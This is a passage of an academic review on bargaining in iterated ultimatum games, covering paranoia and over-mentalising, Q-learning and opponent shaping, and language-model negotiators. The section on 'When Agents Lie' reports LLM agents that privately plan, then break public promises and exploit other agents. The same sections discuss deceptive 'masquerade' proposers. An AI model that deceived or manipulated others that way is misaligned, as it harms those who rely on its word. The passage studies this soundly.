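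Na and colleagues suggest that their participants may have become irritated when the unresponsive team ignored their refusals. If so, some of those refusals came from annoyance rather than a belief that refusing would influence later offers. Researchers using the expected-influence model could mistake one motive for the other, because both lead people to refuse offers that a responder who cared only about money would accept. They could partly separate the two by telling participants that a team's offers are random. People who refused in order to get better offers should then stop, while people who were irritated or cared about fairness might continue.

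### The test that Alon and colleagues proposed

In 2024, Alon and colleagues outlined an experiment to test their theory of paranoia. Each participant would play several iterated ultimatum games, of at least twelve rounds each, against computer-controlled proposers with different depths of mentalising. They would then fit models to each participant's answers to estimate how deeply that person reasoned in each game. The researchers made the following predictions.

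- Most people will adapt their depth to the proposer they face.
- People with high levels of paranoia will reason too deeply about simple proposers. They will start reasoning deeply sooner, and take longer to stop once the situation becomes less competitive.
- Patients with persecutory delusions will make the same mistakes, but more often and more rigidly.
- Drugs that block certain dopamine receptors (D2 and D3) will reduce these mistakes, both in patients and in other people.
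- Against a deceptive DoM(1) proposer, paranoid people and patients will do as well as anyone else, because deep reasoning is useful there.

The last prediction is the most distinctive because over-mentalising should harm paranoid people only when the proposer is simpler than they think. If they simply reasoned badly about others, they should do worse against every kind of proposer.

The threshold proposer would provide an even sharper test. An over-mentaliser should accept its low offers, as the DoM(2) responder does. Alon and colleagues have raised a rival explanation elsewhere, that paranoid people are merely quick to sense that something is wrong, and such people should refuse more of these offers. If paranoid participants did refuse more of them than other people, the loop in the simulations would be a poor explanation of their behaviour, even if a deep-reasoning model fitted their other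 choices well.

Alon and colleagues propose an experiment with proposers at every depth from −1 to 2, but their simulations include none at depth 0 or 2. They would have to define how DoM(0) and DoM(2) proposers behave, or limit the experiment to random, threshold and DoM(1) proposers, which would be enough to cover the main predictions.

People's concern for fairness is a bigger difficulty. Unlike the simulated responders, they care what the proposer could have offered instead. A participant who refuses 0.1 may be bargaining, punishing the proposer or pretending to have a high threshold, and all three look the same in a single round. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that adding a dislike of inequality to their players could change the effects of over-mentalising. Experimenters would therefore need to measure each person's attitude to unfair offers separately, for example with single-round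 offers from strangers, before attributing the remaining refusals to depth of reasoning.

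## Trained agents and language models in repeated bargaining

Alon and colleagues' deceptive agents work out how to deceive by simulating their partner, but many artificial agents have no built-in model of a partner. Some learn only from the results of their own moves, while language models draw on text about bargaining in their training data. If these agents also reject low offers to get better ones, or conceal their preferences, then these behaviors don't depend on how Alon and colleagues built their agents.

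### Why trial and error can favour fair offers

Roth and Erev (1995) found that simple simulated learners, which repeat whatever has earned them high payoffs, can stay far from the one-round prediction for a very long time. This happens even though a responder always earns more in that round by accepting 0.1 than by refusing it. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Learning to Be Imperfect*.

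This happens because the proposer loses more than the responder when a low offer is refused. Suppose responders start out refusing 0.1 half the time and always accept 0.5. A proposer then earns 0.45 on average by offering 0.1 and 0.5 by offering 0.5, so proposers learn to offer 0.5. Responders have much less reason to change, because they lose only 0.1 by refusing 0.1. If the proposers learn first, they stop making low offers, and the responders no longer get the experience that would teach them to accept. Gale and colleagues add that players are likely to make more mistakes when they lose little by them, so responders may go on refusing some low offers indefinitely.

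This explains why responders might be slow to stop refusing. It doesn't show that they can learn to refuse in order to get better offers, which requires them to connect a refusal now with a better offer later.

### Learning to refuse

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, tested this with *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a player keeps a table of how much each move is worth in each situation. Two players divide 1 unit per round and swap roles every time. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. At the same moment, the responder names the lowest offer it will accept, from the same three amounts. The situation is the offer and demand from the previous round. Players usually make the move with the highest value in their table, but 1% of the time they pick at random. After each round, a player updates the value of the move it made:

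value(new) = (1 − α) × value(old) + α × (payoff + γ × best value in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future payoffs count.

When α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9, most pairs settled on offers and demands of 0.5. When γ was also 0.1, they settled on 0.3, because a responder who ignores the future has no reason to demand more.

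The size of the low offer also mattered, and simple arithmetic suggests why. With γ at 0.9, a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. The last column is for a responder that never changes roles (Zheng and colleagues found much the same results with fixed roles). It shows how many times in a row that responder could refuse the low offer and still gain, if the proposer then offered 0.5 forever.

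| Low offer | Fair offers and demands in the simulations | Refusals worth making to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Close to 100% | 15 |
| 0.25 | About 80% | 6 |
| 0.45 | About 50% | None (one refusal only breaks even) |

The pairs reached these outcomes in two phases. In roughly the first 60,000 rounds, they abandoned combinations that led to failed deals. Demands of 0.8 disappeared first, and offers of 0.8 followed because they gave away money without benefiting the proposer. Some pairs then had a proposer offering 0.5 to a responder that would have taken 0.3, until the proposer eventually tried 0.3 and the responder accepted. Low offers spread in a similar way among the undemanding players in Nowak and colleagues' evolutionary model.

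Responders at the low split sometimes demanded 0.5. If the proposer gave in, the fair split became stable. Otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 0.3, and the pair usually stayed there.

Timing matters because a proposer's offers are hard to change once its values have stabilised. At these settings, the stable values are 7 for offering 0.3 and 5 for offering 0.5. A single refusal lowers the 7 only to 6.75. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, the learning rate would have to be 0.8 for one refusal to change the proposer's offer.

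These Q-learning proposers raise their offers because low offers have recently earned them nothing, whereas Kreps and Wilson's proposers give in because they think the responder might be stubborn. Neither player here holds beliefs about the other, so the responder can't deceive the proposer by planting a false one. Its refusals may still look like a bluff to an observer, since it goes back to accepting 0.3 if they fail.

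The responder's task in this study is also easier than in Alon and colleagues' game. The responder commits to a demand before seeing the offer, and the proposer can base its next move on that demand even if the offer met it. In the usual game, the proposer sees only whether the responder accepted. The learners need tens of thousands of rounds, whereas Alon and colleagues' responders have twelve.

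In the 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues report a similar result for the trust game. Q-learners came to trust and to repay trust when they valued both past experience and future rewards. The researchers claim that learners can become fair or trusting without outside help, such as reputation. They also acknowledge that experiments with people have hardly tested this and that other learning rules might produce the same patterns. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives Q-learners fairness as a second goal alongside money. The responder's strategy didn't change steadily in one direction as the pressure to be fair increased, so the effect of adding a fairness goal isn't obvious in advance.

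### Shaping a partner's learning

The Q-learning responder has no model of the proposer's behavior, but it still changes that behavior. An agent could do this deliberately by predicting how its moves will affect what its partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Suppose a proposer keeps a running average of what each offer has earned and always makes the offer with the higher average. Its average is 0.7 for offering 0.3 and 0.5 for offering 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each refusal of 0.3 reduces the first average by a tenth, to 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and then 0.46. After four refusals, the proposer switches to 0.5. If the responder accepts 0.5 from then on, it gets 4 units over twelve rounds, compared with 3.6 if it had accepted 0.3 every time.

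A responder that also learned by trial and error might give up after two or three refusals because it had seen no benefit. One that understood the proposer's learning rule would know that it needed to refuse exactly four times. It would also know that if the proposer tried 0.3 again, accepting once would raise the average for 0.3 to only 0.48, but accepting a second time would raise it to just over 0.5 and bring back the low offers.

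This is manipulation without deception under the distinction Alon and colleagues draw, because the proposer tracks only what its offers have earned and does not estimate the responder's threshold.

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) comes close to testing this in an ultimatum game over $10. When both agents learned only from their own earnings, the proposer learned to make unfair offers and the responder accepted everything. The paper then used a language model's example answers to train responders that refused some offers. Play settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder when the responder refused anything below 20%, and on about 50:50 when it refused unequal splits.

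A firm responder can therefore teach a proposer to offer more. However, the researchers set each responder's firmness, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would discover this method by itself. People seem to understand it, because Treiman, Ho and Kool's participants gave up money to teach an AI to make fairer offers.

### Language models haggling over ten dollars

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the ultimatum game, though the model hasn't learned the game by playing it thousands of times. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. GPT-4 made the textbook moves in the standard version but didn't fully carry them over to a version with one more turn. A model's refusals may therefore partly reflect text about human players in its training data.

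According to the summary of earlier work in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), language models tend to refuse low offers unless the prompt tells them to maximise their own gain, although results vary between models and prompts.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, varied the instructions systematically. They told each proposer and each responder to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. They also used five ways of prompting the models to reason:

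- no reasoning;
- step-by-step reasoning;
- reasoning about the player's own beliefs, desires and intentions;
- reasoning about the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions;
- reasoning about both.

Six models played ten games in each of the 45 combinations, for a total of 2,700 games. (The paper calls reasoning about oneself "zero-order" theory of mind, which isn't the same as DoM(0), since a DoM(0) player models its partner.)

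The players had up to five rounds to divide $10. After a refusal, the proposer made a new offer for the same money. The first acceptance ended the game, so accepting a low offer couldn't lead to worse offers later. Reputation therefore matters little when players bargain over a single sum like this.

A responder also loses much less by refusing than it would in the iterated game. If it turns down $3 in the first round, it loses nothing as long as it gets at least $3 later, whereas each refusal in Alon and colleagues' game destroys a whole unit. Yadav and colleagues define economic rationality as accepting the first offer. That seems too strict, because a responder who cares only about money could sensibly refuse if it expected a better offer in the next round.

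Yadav and colleagues set expected shares, based on earlier experiments with people, to measure how human the play was. For example, a greedy proposer should ask to keep at least 70%, and a greedy responder should hold out for at least 60%. Fair players should aim for half. These standards are rough because no people played the same five rounds with the same instructions.

When both players had instructions to be fair, every game ended in agreement, almost always in the first round. The other pairings often needed more rounds. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games but settled for only 60–64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect that developers' training for cooperative behaviour makes the models less greedy than instructed, though they didn't compare these models with versions that lacked such training. (In October 2026 they corrected their analysis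 of these strategies, which had included combinations that never occurred. The corrected version finds that models nearly always came closer to the human standard when they followed their instructions.)

The evidence that thinking about the partner helps is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, prompting a proposer to think about the responder brought its opening offer about $0.16 closer to the human standard, but prompting it not to reason at all brought the offer $0.14 closer (the scores appear to be in dollars). Reasoning about both players brought accepted offers closer to the standard, but it made refusals less human than step-by-step reasoning did. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between related games, the effects of the instructions largely held, but most effects of the reasoning prompts did not.

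It is also hard to tell what these players believe. For a language model, the only evidence available is its own written account of its beliefs. Three of the researchers often disagreed about whether a model's reasoning matched its assigned personality, and GPT-4o's judgements of the same responders barely correlated with theirs.

### Language models over several rounds

In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), GPT played five rounds of the ultimatum game. It refused offers most often in the third round and almost never in the first or last.

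*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a ten-round game played by 300 pairs of language-model agents. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. Refusals rose to 19.0% in round 7 and dropped to about 2% by the end. The paper presents this as a sign that the agents punish unfairness as people do.

Concern for fairness alone doesn't explain why the responders refused least at the end, when the average offer was lowest. This fits a responder that knows a refusal in the last round can't improve later offers. But a responder that refused only to raise offers should do so early, when the most rounds remain. These agents may have refused few early offers because they were fairly generous, then refused more as offers fell. They may also have learned about last-round effects from reading about such games.

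*Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) describes a language-model responder that was instructed to be fair. The responder wrote that it would hold out for $0.40 and consider lowering its limit to $0.30 if it had no suitable offer by the final round. This shows that a language model can connect refusals with later offers, at least in a written plan.

In the ten-round game, however, the average offer fell despite refusals, whereas Na and colleagues' human participants raised offers by refusing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the responsive team in that study was programmed to reward refusals. The language-model proposers may have behaved more like threshold proposers that had learned from early acceptances that they could offer less. To test this, researchers would need to report how each proposer changed its offer after a refusal. They could also pair the same language-model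 responders with random, threshold and disguised proposers.

Reputation may not affect language models as theory predicts. *CoopEval* (2026) tested ways of sustaining cooperation in several social dilemmas, though not in the ultimatum game. Letting models see a partner's past behaviour with others worked significantly worse than having the same partners meet repeatedly, and more detailed histories made reputation slightly less effective. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although in theory a good reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue. In the reputation condition, 58% of the models' explanations for their choices mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies.

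Ending games at random, as *CoopEval* does, would help separate bargaining from last-round effects. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also ends its "Trust Game" at random. Despite its name, this game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation in it doesn't measure trust the way Berg and colleagues' investment game does.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can make false promises, unlike the players in Alon and colleagues' game. Groups of five language-model agents played six games, none of them the ultimatum game, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action.

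The agents broke promises almost always in some games and hardly ever in others. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. Where broken promises were most common, more than 90% of them already appeared in the agents' private plans. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which everyone loses unless one agent makes a sacrifice, only 4.5% of its broken promises were planned, so most were departures from the plan.

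The procedure may have encouraged planned lies. In the planning prompt, the researchers asked each agent what it intended to do and, separately, what it would say in public, and told it to maximise its own outcome. The agent saw its private plan again before making its final choice, which made the plan easier to follow. The researchers didn't instruct the agents to lie, but the results don't show how often the same models would deceive others without these prompts. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

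False announcements don't always cause harm. In the *diner's dilemma*, five people split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others pay for most of it. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of only Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned almost 3 points each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke promises about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. The Llama agents' false announcements don't meet Alon and colleagues' condition that deception must harm the victim.

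Mixed groups produced clearer exploitation. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, a single Llama agent averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, whereas GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone announces, as it did in its own groups. But announcements seem to have had some influence, since the Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Either way, it didn't start protecting itself over ten rounds of losses. The deceived responder in Alon and colleagues' simulations also fails to protect itself, but in that case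 the cause is known to be a gap in its list of partner types.

The groups that mixed GPT and Claude also show that the word "trust" can be misleading. Both models ordered the expensive dish every round, and at first they usually announced the cheap one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. They had become more predictable but no more cooperative, and they earned no more than before, yet the trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5.

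None of this shows whether a language model would invent the masquerade in the ultimatum game. An announcement doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, while an opening offer of 0.4 reduces it by 0.4 if the responder accepts. A responder could ignore announcements but still be fooled by offers. Private plans, as used by Shi and colleagues, would help test for the masquerade. If a proposer wrote before its first offer that it wanted to look random so that the responder would stop refusing, and then lowered its offers, that would be good evidence of planned deception. Without such a plan, a high opening offer followed by low ones would be much weaker evidence, because the proposer might only be testing how little the responder would accept.

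### Trust as a running score

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose a simple defence called *Emergent Trust Learning*. An agent keeps a trust score, *T*, between −1 and 1 and updates it after each round:

*T*(new) = *T* + *a* × *s* − *b* × *d* + *c* × (*T*(average) − *T*).

Here *s* measures how well the round went for the agent, and *d* how badly or unfairly it went. *T*(average) is a smoothed long-term score, and *a*, *b* and *c* set the weight of each part. The agent usually repeats moves that have worked when trust is high and the situation looks stable, and experiments more when trust is less stable. The agent does not need a model of its partner's beliefs or goals.

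Chen and colleagues tested the method in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with games of 500 rounds. The opponents included agents that always defected and agents that cooperated for a while before defecting. The trust-learning agent lost some early rounds to defectors, then cooperated less. With cooperative partners, it settled into mutual cooperation. It had the highest overall success rate, ahead of well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat.

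The long games make this look easier than it would be in a short one. If the agent took ten rounds to stop cooperating with a constant defector, it would lose about 10 points out of 500. In a twelve-round game, it would have only two rounds left to benefit from the change. Success also requires averaging more than 2.5 points per round, which is impossible against a constant defector because defecting in return earns only 1. The success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent limits its losses to such opponents.

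The method does have one advantage over the ℵ-mechanism, which is that trust can recover. The ℵ-mechanism never restores a partner type it has ruled out. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, four agents on different floors of a tower share food that passes from top to bottom. The researchers forced all four to take too much for the first 200 episodes. Once the agents could learn again, they recovered, and after about 3,000 more episodes their success rate was above 90%.

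The method would be hard to apply to the ultimatum game, because a responder that withdraws trust loses money unless the proposer responds with better offers. Threshold and random proposers both make low offers, so a trust score based only on results would fall against both and couldn't show whether refusing would help.
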